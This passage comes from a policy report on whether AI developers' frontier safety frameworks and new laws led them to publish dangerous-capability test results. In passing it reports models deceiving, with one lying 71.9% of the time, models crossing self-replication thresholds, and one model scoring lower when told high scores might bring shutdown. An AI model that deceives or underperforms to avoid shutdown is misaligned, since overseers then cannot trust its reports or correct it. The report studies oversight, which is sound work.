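Its point about scrutiny is better. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and can remove its refusals first. But if outsiders start testing after the release and find something alarming, it is too late to recall the weights.

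### Shanghai AI Laboratory as an outside tester

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this kind of testing on a large scale. It never signed the Seoul commitments, but it wrote a framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

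In July 2025 the laboratory applied these lines to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, and the rest from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed work before anyone made stronger claims.

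The public therefore got threshold findings about companies that had published no thresholds of their own. But those findings don't bind the companies. If the laboratory places a DeepSeek model in the yellow zone, it can't make DeepSeek add safeguards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title. They tested 13 models, including MiniMax-M2.1, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and two from Alibaba, but none from DeepSeek or Mistral. The update covers hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication, but does not reassess biological and chemical risks, for which the first report offered the least reassurance.

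Liu and colleagues found that the models solved easy and medium Cybench challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong. Nine months after the testing period ended, Mistral was advertising a score of 93% on the same benchmark. Outside tests can go out of date within months, so a company that releases a new model can't rely on tests of an older one.

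The laboratory also develops its own models, the Intern series, but neither set of models it tested includes any of them. Its reports therefore aren't evidence that a framework makes a developer report on its own models, though they are good evidence that an organisation can write a framework and publish results without signing the Seoul commitments.

### Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Outside tests of these companies' models don't establish what the companies themselves tested or reported, so this report doesn't assign a reporting level to any of the four. The Future of Life Institute describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and credits it with some safety research and with measures against threats from models in internal use. It also credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, though that is different from an ability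 to help an attacker. The institute found no progress to highlight at DeepSeek.

Responses to the institute's survey also don't correspond exactly to which companies have frameworks. Axios reports that xAI, which has a framework, did not respond, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Z.ai, which has no framework, must therefore have been among the five companies that did.

Some capability figures reach the public through competitors. Mistral published these in its announcement of Large 4:

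| Model | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Malicious hacking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 97% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 36% | 87% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | 51% |

The second column comes from an independent firm, and the third comes from Mistral's own tests of its rivals. DeepSeek had the most capable open model in Mistral's comparison, and a different DeepSeek model refused only about half of the malicious requests. Readers would want both figures for the same model, but a competitor such as Mistral has no duty to supply them.

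It can also be unclear who is responsible for testing when one company resells another's model. Cybernews reports that Mistral began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its own customers in August 2026. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had a published framework two months earlier, so customers could not look up either company's threshold for withholding the model.

### What the comparison can show

A company doesn't need a framework to publish capability tests. Mistral published hacking scores without one, and Meta published two Llama 3 uplift studies before it had one.

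The reporting levels can't show how much difference a framework makes, because the scale caps companies without one at level 1. Part of any gap between companies with and without a framework therefore comes from how the scale is defined. Comparing which tests each company reported is fairer.

Hacking tests are a poor basis for this comparison because security skills help sell a model. Mistral had a commercial reason to publish its hacking scores, as Microsoft did with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Knowledge of how to make weapons has no such market, so biological and chemical tests better indicate whether a company is reporting on risk. Amazon, xAI and Meta all published results from such tests after they had frameworks. Microsoft had a framework but published none for the MAI models. Mistral had no framework and does not appear to have published any for Large 4. This pattern fits the view that frameworks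 matter, but it rests on very few companies.

Companies with frameworks could also report more tests because companies already inclined to test were the ones that wrote frameworks. Suppose five of ten developers have a strong safety team. Four of those five write a framework, as does one of the five without a team. Every company with a team reports testing its models for weapons capabilities, and no other company does, including the one with a framework. Then 80% of the companies with frameworks report tests, compared with 20% of those without, even though the frameworks had no effect.

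Differences between the real companies make this plausible. Meta and Amazon were both testing for weapons risks before they had frameworks. According to Cybernews, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American AI executives' warnings about an existential threat as self-serving. A company whose leader holds that view is less likely to write a framework or pay for a study of pathogens.

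Open weights and national rules also complicate the comparison. Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek all release open-weight models, which gives them a reason not to look for alarming results, as it did Meta in its Llama years. The Future of Life Institute attributes its ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation. These companies may answer to their government in ways that would not show up in a search for published frameworks.

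Mistral could provide a cleaner test if Large 4 or a successor falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, which would require the company to write a framework. If its next model card then included biological and chemical test results, Mistral's prior enthusiasm for such tests would be unlikely to explain them. It would still be hard to tell whether the framework or the law requiring it had led Mistral to report the results.

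## What outside assessors found

Several outside groups have put the same questions to many companies at once. This reduces the risk of judging some companies more harshly than others, which can happen when someone reads their documents one at a time. The groups mostly agree on which late adopters began to publish capability tests, but they measured different things, and none checked whether the published tests took place as described.

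### A report card nine days after the deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, was the first to check. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had adopted policies for evaluating severe risks by 10 February 2025. On 19 February it announced that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

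At least three of the ten companies Midas marked down, including Meta, must have published a framework. According to METR's list, only seven of the original sixteen companies had not published one by then. Midas's main complaint about the frameworks was that their risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

In its announcement, Midas gives a grade only for Anthropic and doesn't explain how it weighed its criteria. The tracker's creator called it one opinionated take and planned to keep it up to date, but Midas does not appear to have announced a second round of results. The verdict on xAI became outdated especially quickly, because xAI published its draft framework the next day. The tracker was also published too early to show whether frameworks changed reporting, since the late adopters had released hardly any models under them.

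### The AI Safety Index before and after

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Its staff compile grading sheets from companies' public documents and answers to a survey. Outside experts then grade each company from A to F in several domains. For the 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

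Risk assessment is the domain that matters most here. Its six indicators are capability tests, efforts to draw out a model's full ability, uplift studies, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found substantive capability tests at three of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and their model cards had 36, 16 and 8 pages on frontier risks, respectively. None of the late adopters in that edition had published any figures from such tests. The table compares those late adopters in 2025 and a year later, and adds Mistral, which joined the Index in 2026.

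| Late adopter | July 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: weapons and hacking tests described without figures | Muse Spark: results and risk ratings for weapons, hacking and loss of control | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 3: nothing | Grok 4.1: results for biology, chemistry, hacking and deception | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM-4: nothing | GLM-5: one hacking benchmark, which the institute did not count as risk assessment | F |
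| Mistral | Not covered | Large 3: nothing | F |

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, also got an F in 2026, and the institute found no capability tests for their models either.

Meta and xAI clearly changed their reporting. Z.ai's one result was 43.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws that Meta and xAI also used. Z.ai presented the score as evidence of general skill, but it also indicates hacking ability, and a model that could reproduce two in five known flaws warranted some discussion of misuse.

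The Future of Life Institute also recorded how far companies had carried out their Seoul promise. It listed Meta's framework as published and "substantially implemented", xAI's as published with implementation in progress, and no framework for Z.ai or Mistral. The entry for Meta is weak evidence because it is probably Meta's own assessment. Its wording matches an answer from Anthropic that the institute attributes to the survey, which Meta also answered.

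### Why Meta got only a D+

Meta's report on Muse Spark reached level 3, the highest reporting level, but the Index requires much more, and even the three leaders got only a C+. On its grading scale, a C means partial assessments with uneven validity and little outside input, and a D means fragmented assessments with weak methods and no external review.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of risks. The institute's reviewers faulted Meta for omitting tests of manipulation, but Meta's framework doesn't list manipulation as a risk area, so Meta could keep its own promise and still lose marks. The reviewers also criticised xAI for "gaping holes", including the lack of any results on AI research, which had no separate category in xAI's framework at the time.

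Other gaps were common to the whole industry. The institute found no uplift study for any of the nine models it examined, although Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model. It also found no case of outside experts independently reviewing a company's own capability tests.

Meta did better on outside testing of the model itself than its grade suggests. The institute lists eight organisations that contributed to the work on Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. Testers could use a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and they finished before Meta deployed the model widely inside the company. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad internal use. The institute couldn't establish whether Meta's testers had financial ties to the company or were free to publish their findings. Z.ai told the institute that it had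 commissioned no outside tests before release.

### What the Index missed

The 2026 edition was already out of date when it came out. The institute graded xAI on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published the card for Grok 4.20 almost two months before the evidence cutoff. That card included a sabotage audit, which might have raised xAI's grade, and much worse results on hijacking and malicious tasks, which might have lowered it. Mistral's F is for Large 3, so it doesn't reflect the hacking scores Mistral published with Large 4 in the autumn.

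The Future of Life Institute also wrote that xAI assigned no formal threshold for deception, but xAI had set a 50% limit on MASK, which the Grok 4.1 card doesn't mention. Reviewers who relied on the sheet would not have learned that Grok 4.1 met that limit by one percentage point.

The grade also partly measures a company's willingness to cooperate with an advocacy group, because companies that answer the survey can fill gaps in their public documents. Meta and Z.ai answered it in 2026, while xAI and Mistral did not. The institute can't verify the answers and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

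The overall grade is also a poor measure of capability testing. xAI's overall grade fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026, even though the company was still publishing capability results. The grade also reflects matters other than capability testing, such as whistleblower protection, military work, reports that people used Grok to make sexualised images of minors, and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

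The reviewers set their own weights within each domain, and the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed on Meta's D+ or whether some gave it a C and others an F.

### Without Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA

The Index covers only four of the seventeen late adopters, and omits Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by their investment in frontier models. It also made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

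Among the four remaining late adopters, frameworks and testing appear to match in every case. Meta and xAI have frameworks and published results, while Z.ai and Mistral have no frameworks and got an F. Amazon would also fit this pattern, but Microsoft would not, because it had a framework but published no capability tests for MAI-Thinking-1, which it released the day before the institute stopped collecting evidence. NVIDIA would be hard to classify because it says it isn't developing frontier models.

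The omission also affects the finding on independent review. METR's review of Amazon's AI research tests for Nova Premier covered only one of three risk areas, but it was closer to an independent review of a company's tests than anything the institute found at the nine companies in the Index, including the leaders.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues covered far more late adopters, but they graded only the frameworks. Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, they compared twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Scores range from 0% if the framework doesn't mention a criterion to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

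Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The study includes a quotation and a reason for each score, so a company that disagrees with a score can see what it was based on. This makes the study much easier to check than the Index.

The table lists the scores of the nine late adopters that have frameworks, alongside what those companies have published about their own models. The governance column covers decision-making, oversight and auditing, and is one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score.

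| Company | Overall score | Governance score | Published capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 38% | None in its transparency report |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | Yes, in detail from 2026 |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Yes, for two models |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Hacking results for one specialised model |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Yes, for most models since August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Not rated |
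| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not rated |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards.

The scores do not reliably predict what a company will report. Amazon and Microsoft have the same overall score, but Amazon published results in all three of its risk areas, while Microsoft published none for its main reasoning model. G42 has the highest score of the nine but has published no results for either of its thresholds.

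G42's lead also depends entirely on governance. On the other three parts, Meta averages about 23% and G42 about 20%. G42 earned its governance marks for promises, including an annual external review that it had not publicly shown to have happened. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it may mean only that G42 took good advice, but an outside scorer would have made G42's score more convincing.

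At least one finding looks too harsh. The study concludes that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. xAI's August 2025 framework did set the 1 in 20 limit on restricted questions, though the assessors may have discounted it because xAI didn't specify whether jailbreaks count. The scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and Meta and xAI have since replaced theirs.

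### The White House promises as a precedent

Many of these companies had made similar promises before. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and report publicly on their abilities and limits. Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA all signed, and this group includes the three large companies missing from the Index.

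In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the signatories on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The signatories did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%.

The 52% average covers all eight promises, not just capability testing. If the eight counted equally, the average without weight security would be about 57%. The security score may be low partly because companies don't want to tell thieves how they protect their models. But the wide gap between OpenAI and the average does show that companies that signed the same text published very different amounts of evidence. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, since neither set of promises provided for an inspector.

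### One company, five verdicts

Assessments of Meta differ widely without any of them being wrong. The table includes AI Lab Watch, an independent website that rates AI companies. Stelling and colleagues compare its scores with their own.

| Assessment | What it graded | Meta's result | Google DeepMind's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether the company had kept every part of the Seoul promise | Fell short | Not given |
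| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Published capability tests | Minimal detail, no figures | Substantive results |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 5% | 20% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the 2025 framework | 21% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Risk assessment for the flagship model | D+ | C+ |

Assessors rated Meta above Google DeepMind when they looked only at the frameworks, but below it when they also considered tests and research. Meta's 2025 framework described concrete disasters and the steps leading to them, while Google DeepMind's wording left more room for discretion. The July 2025 and July 2026 capability-test sheets are the most useful for judging whether frameworks led to reporting, because they show what the same developer had published at each date.

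Midas, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, and Stelling and colleagues all criticize vague thresholds. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, although its reviewers did the scoring themselves.

### Checking that the tests happened as described

All these assessments rely largely on what companies choose to disclose. If a company misreported a test, the assessors would probably repeat the mistake. A third-party compliance review is meant to catch such errors by giving an outside reviewer access to the company's internal records. The reviewer checks whether the company did what it had promised and reported it accurately.

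A reviewer could check the results from Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model Heron solved nine of forty hacking exercises, without running a new test. They would count the successes in the logs. They would also check that Larkfield had tested the version it released, that content filters were off if Larkfield claimed so in the card, and that nobody had left out a run with fifteen successes without disclosing it. Finally, they would compare the test dates with Larkfield's promise to test before release.

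Such a review could have caught xAI's English-only refusal test before xAI corrected the error. Someone with the logs could also check in an afternoon whether xAI ran Grok 4.5's tests of hazardous knowledge with or without safeguards.

To decide whether nine out of forty was reassuring, the reviewer would also have to judge whether the exercises were hard enough and whether the company drew the right conclusion from them. The Future of Life Institute looks for both kinds of scrutiny in its indicator on independent review. It also asks who the reviewers are, whether they have conflicts of interest, whether they are allowed to repeat the tests, and whether the company publishes their findings in full.

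Illinois has turned part of this idea into law. According to the institute's summary of SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, which include following a framework and publishing summaries of risk assessments and their results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

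This would give the public much better evidence than another report card, but the reviewers of the Index worry that companies and regulators will treat audits as a formality. Redactions could also remove details that outsiders need, though some would be justified because a full log of a biology test might itself be dangerous. An audit against a weak framework is also easy to pass. Cohere's framework doesn't call for weapons tests, so an auditor could find the company fully compliant without any test results on pathogens.

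## How much of the reporting the frameworks caused

Only four of the nine late adopters with a framework (Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft) have models with a reporting level, so any conclusion about cause depends on them. The table counts only published test results. Amazon and Meta mentioned capability tests in their April 2025 model cards but gave no results there.

| Late adopter | First framework | Next major model | First test results since then | Delay after that model's launch | Highest reporting level | Repeated? |
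|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably 9 February 2025 | Nova Premier, 30 April 2025 | July 2025, for Nova Premier | At least two months | 3 | Yes, for Nova 2 Lite |
| xAI | Draft 20 February 2025, final 20 August 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, for Grok 4 | 42 days | 2 | Yes |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Llama 4, April 2025 | April 2026, for Muse Spark | Up to 20 days | 3 | Yes |
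| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | July 2026, for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, hacking only | None apparent | 1 | Not rated |
| Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA | July 2024 to March 2025 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Mistral AI | None | No framework to count from | October 2026, for Mistral Large 4, hacking only | None apparent | 1 | Not rated |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Samsung | None for severe risks | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

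Amazon published its first results about five months after its framework. xAI took six months, counting from its draft, while Meta took almost fifteen and Microsoft more than seventeen. Having a framework was not enough to make all four companies publish results for the first major models they released under one. Amazon and xAI did, though late. Meta released Llama 4 without any. Microsoft does not appear to have published any for MAI-1-preview, and it published none for MAI-Thinking-1 the following June.

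A framework could still be one of several causes. Four questions help separate its effect from the others: whether the company reported capability test results before it had a framework, whether the report depends on what is in the framework, whether similar companies without a framework did not report results, and whether reporting began before the law required it.

### Reporting before the framework

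Meta published two uplift studies of Llama 3 before it published a framework, so it didn't need one to report capability tests. The Seoul commitments, which it had signed two months before releasing the studies, may have encouraged it to report them. But experiments with dozens of participants take time to plan, so Meta had probably begun the studies before it signed.

Amazon had described some red-teaming in December 2024, without thresholds. The scored benchmarks and the threshold findings came only after the framework.

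The contrast is sharpest at xAI, which published nothing for Grok 3 and has since reported tests for at least six models. But xAI already had a draft framework when it released Grok 4 without a card, so the draft alone didn't lead it to report. It then published the final framework and the Grok 4 card on the same day. xAI probably decided on both together, in which case the framework didn't cause the card. The later cards are better evidence that the framework had an effect, because xAI could have stopped publishing them once the criticism had died down.

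Microsoft released its first MAI models after it had a framework, so there is no earlier MAI reporting to compare.

### What the reports take from the frameworks

Amazon's two papers would make little sense without its framework. In them, Amazon goes through the framework's three risk areas in order and judges each model against the wording of the threshold. The part on automated AI research is the strongest evidence that the framework led to the reporting. It includes the result that Nova Premier submitted a file that crashed, which would not attract customers. Amazon had little other reason to publish that result or to ask METR to read the transcripts.

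xAI's reporting is less closely tied to its framework. The Grok 4 card reports the benchmarks that xAI names in its framework, but most of these are public tests that other developers also use, and xAI never compares a result with its threshold. It could have written most of the card without a framework. However, xAI probably ran the dishonesty test because it had named it in the framework six days earlier. A company that wanted only to look responsible would be unlikely to have volunteered a lying rate of 71.9% for a coding model.

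Meta's Muse Spark report closely follows the list of contents in its 2026 framework, but Meta announced that framework on launch day. As with xAI's first card, this timing makes it hard to tell whether the framework caused the reporting. Microsoft's card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash shows no clear sign that a framework shaped it.

### Companies without a framework

Mistral and Z.ai published scores on hacking tests but apparently nothing on biological or chemical weapons. Both cases fit the idea that companies report on weapons only when they have a framework, though companies already inclined to test may also be more likely to write frameworks.

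Microsoft and Amazon are a more useful comparison, because both had a framework and neither was clearly at the frontier. Amazon tests its models directly against its thresholds, and it published results from weapons-related tests. Microsoft, which published no such results, starts with a general screening that can make direct tests unnecessary. The content of a company's framework therefore seems to affect its reporting more than simply having one.

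### What the laws require companies to publish

Three sets of rules now cover this reporting. The EU's code of practice is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are binding. The California dates in the table come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by another law firm.

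| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Final text 10 July 2025; the AI Act's duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Usually those above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs, from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same limits |
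| What the public gets | A summary with high-level results, but only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
| Deadline for the public | None stated | Release day | Release day |
| Late adopters affected | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code; xAI signed its safety chapter; Meta refused | Probably xAI and Meta; others if they train a large enough model | The same, for models in New York |

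Under the EU code, the regulator gets far more information than the public does. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part, *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists what companies send to the EU's AI Office: all relevant test results, an explanation of the scoring, comparisons with human scores where these exist, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office normally gets this by release day, but it can allow 15 more working days if the company sends an interim report.

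The code requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They don't have to publish one if the new model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model, which can be one they released before the code existed. A company could therefore comply fully with the code without publishing any test scores.

These duties apply only to models that are advanced enough, whether or not the developer signed the code. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such a model. Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that Meta had announced it would not sign, saying the code restricts innovation. The AI Act still applies to any covered model Meta offers in the EU. According to the European Commission, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

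California requires companies to disclose more. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a covered company to publish its framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company also has to publish summaries of the model's risk assessments and their results, which can go in a model card. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

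The law doesn't specify which tests companies must run, but it closes two gaps that some late adopters' frameworks left open. First, it defines a frontier model by computing power, so NVIDIA couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that its model was no better than the best existing one. Second, it lets a company disregard a risk if the same information is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. Meta adopted almost the same baseline in its 2026 framework, possibly because of the law.

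Few late adopters clearly reach California's computing threshold. By the earlier estimate, Microsoft used about one-fourteenth of the required computing for MAI-Thinking-1 and probably about a fifth for MAI-Base-2. To reach the threshold, Mistral Large 4 would have to be trained on about 320 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as MAI-Thinking-1. xAI seems to consider itself covered, since it states in its December 2025 framework that the document complies with the law. Meta easily meets the revenue condition, but whether the law covers Muse Spark depends on how much computing Meta used for it.

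New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The act was not yet in effect when the companies in the table published their first results, so it could have influenced those results only if the companies were preparing for it.

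### Which reports came before the duties

Amazon's reporting on Nova Premier is the strongest evidence on this test. Amazon published its threshold findings in April 2025 and its results in July, before the AI Act's duties applied and before California had a law. It knew European rules were coming, because drafts of the EU's code of practice were already public. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what companies were already doing. But preparing for the EU rules would explain Amazon's testing better than its decision to publish, since the code asks companies to make so little public.

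The Nova 2 Lite paper came out 26 days after California's law took effect. But Amazon had released the model in December, and the paper follows the one from July, so the law isn't needed to explain the paper. If Amazon had launched a covered model in January and waited eight weeks to publish the results, it would have broken the law.

xAI published its first results 18 days after the EU duties began. This makes its August 2025 documents weaker evidence for the frameworks than Amazon's. The EU rules still don't explain them well, because Grok 4 was already on the market and the code would have sent the detailed results to the AI Office. xAI had published four cards by the end of 2025, three of them before California's governor signed the law. From Grok 4.20 onwards, the law could explain the cards without any help from the framework.

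The law also requires more than xAI promised. Two days before it took effect, xAI still listed benchmark results among the things it "may publish". If the law covers Grok, xAI must publish a summary of the results for every new frontier model.

Meta's 2026 reports are also hard to credit to its framework. In April, Meta promised a report for each frontier release, but California already required one for any model above the limit. If the law covers Muse Spark, it also covers substantially modified versions, so Meta may have written the June and July reports to comply with the law rather than to keep its promise. In that case, the law would also have required a summary on 8 April, which makes it somewhat more likely that the report dated 28 April was a revision.

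The law can't explain how much Meta published. Meta could have complied with a few pages of summaries, without reporting that its model scored lower when told that high scores might lead to a shutdown. The additional detail must be due to Meta's framework, its safety staff or its wish to look serious about risk.

When Microsoft released its main model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026, it published no capability test results, even though it had a framework. The model was probably too small for either the EU or the California rules to apply. In 2025, Amazon's framework had led it to publish results without any legal duty to do so.

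### Criticism, customers, staff and stronger models

Public criticism probably explains the timing of xAI's first card, which came five weeks after critics attacked the company for releasing Grok 4 without one. But the criticism was effective partly because of the Seoul commitments. xAI had promised to publish a framework and missed its own deadline, so critics could accuse it of breaking its word as well as being careless. Criticism is less likely to explain Amazon's July paper, since there is no sign of a similar dispute over Nova Premier.

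Customer demand explains why Microsoft and Mistral, which were selling to security teams, reported hacking results, but it doesn't explain the biology results. Amazon had already told buyers in its April card that its model was safe, so a wish to satisfy them doesn't explain why the July paper added Nemesys's less reassuring finding on biology.

The staff of Meta's new superintelligence division explain its reporting at least as well as its new framework does. Hiring can also be how a framework takes effect, because someone has to run the tests it calls for. But Meta might well have published a similar report in 2026 if it had hired the same team and never promised anything in Seoul. Amazon's reporting is harder to explain without its framework, because its first results came only months after the framework and used the framework's terms throughout.

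A model's capability seems to have much less effect on whether a company reports test results than on how much it has to explain. Muse Spark scored almost twice as high as Llama 4 Maverick on the virology test, and Grok 4 scored far above the experts. Results like these give a company reason to explain what it did about them. But Amazon published Nova Premier's scores even though the model trailed the leaders, and Mistral apparently published nothing on biology even though it had one of the strongest open models for hacking.

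Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made it look normal to include weapons and hacking tests in a model card. The late adopters used many of the same tests and sometimes the same outside testers. They also modelled their frameworks on the leaders' frameworks, so a company that imitated the leaders would probably have produced both a framework and a model card with these tests. The timing counts a little against pure imitation. Amazon and xAI could have copied the leaders' cards in 2024, but they started reporting test results after they had promised to publish frameworks, though some of the tests they used didn't exist until 2025.

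Amazon's framework probably caused much of its reporting in 2025. xAI's framework shaped its choice of tests and perhaps led it to keep publishing model cards, but criticism seems to have forced it to publish the first one. Meta's first framework had little publicly visible effect, and the effect of its second is hard to separate from the effects of new staff and a new law. Microsoft's framework did not clearly cause any reported result for its MAI models.

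### From voluntary frameworks to law

This may understate the frameworks' influence, because legislators could have copied from them. If so, some of the reporting that the law now requires would be due to the voluntary frameworks.

The California law's findings support this idea. They describe publishing a framework as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. They add that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and conclude that reporting has to be mandatory. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this almost word for word. Legislators in both states thus took the frameworks as proof that companies could do such reporting, but concluded from the uneven reporting that not all of them would do it voluntarily.

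The bill's history also supports this. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed the latest amendments, in which legislators recast the "safety and security protocols" required by earlier versions as frontier AI frameworks. The committee noted that companies usually disclose risks in model cards, which vary widely in detail. The bill then allowed companies to use the same cards to comply. The law's two main documents are therefore close copies of the two that companies were already publishing.

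Legislators also removed much of what went beyond voluntary practice. To meet opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of models that companies use internally confidential. The remaining provisions mostly made the voluntary practices a legal duty.

The evidence for a link to the Seoul commitments is strongest in New York. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, said that it largely seeks to replicate voluntary commitments, including those from the Seoul summit, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. He later said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports. A co-sponsor made a similar point in a press release quoted by ASIS International,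 a security association. These politicians were defending the bill against industry opposition, so they had good reason to present it as something companies had already accepted. But the bill's text supports their claim on frameworks, thresholds and public reporting.

It is less clear that the late adopters made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and their example might have been enough. In 2024, when hardly any late adopter had a framework, California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits. The governor vetoed it. The Assembly committee lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by the governor's expert group as inspirations for SB 53, but not the Seoul commitments. Nine more frameworks did make it easier to call the practice an industry standard, and harder for companies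 to call it impractical.

In Europe, the drafters revised the code several times with feedback from companies, and defined "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. This gave existing frameworks an obvious way to influence the rules. The overlap that Stelling, Yang and colleagues documented between the draft and company practice is consistent with copying, but it would also appear if the drafters and companies had consulted the same experts.

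By 2026, regulation was also shaping the frameworks. Microsoft revised its framework with the new laws in mind, and xAI took its risk areas from the EU code. California also made precise commitments riskier, because a covered company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out in their assessment of the twelve frameworks that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. However, it is easier to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than a vague one. xAI removed both of its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, but it had kept them in the version it wrote specifically for that law, so fear of a fine is only a possible motive.

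### Where testing spread and where it didn't

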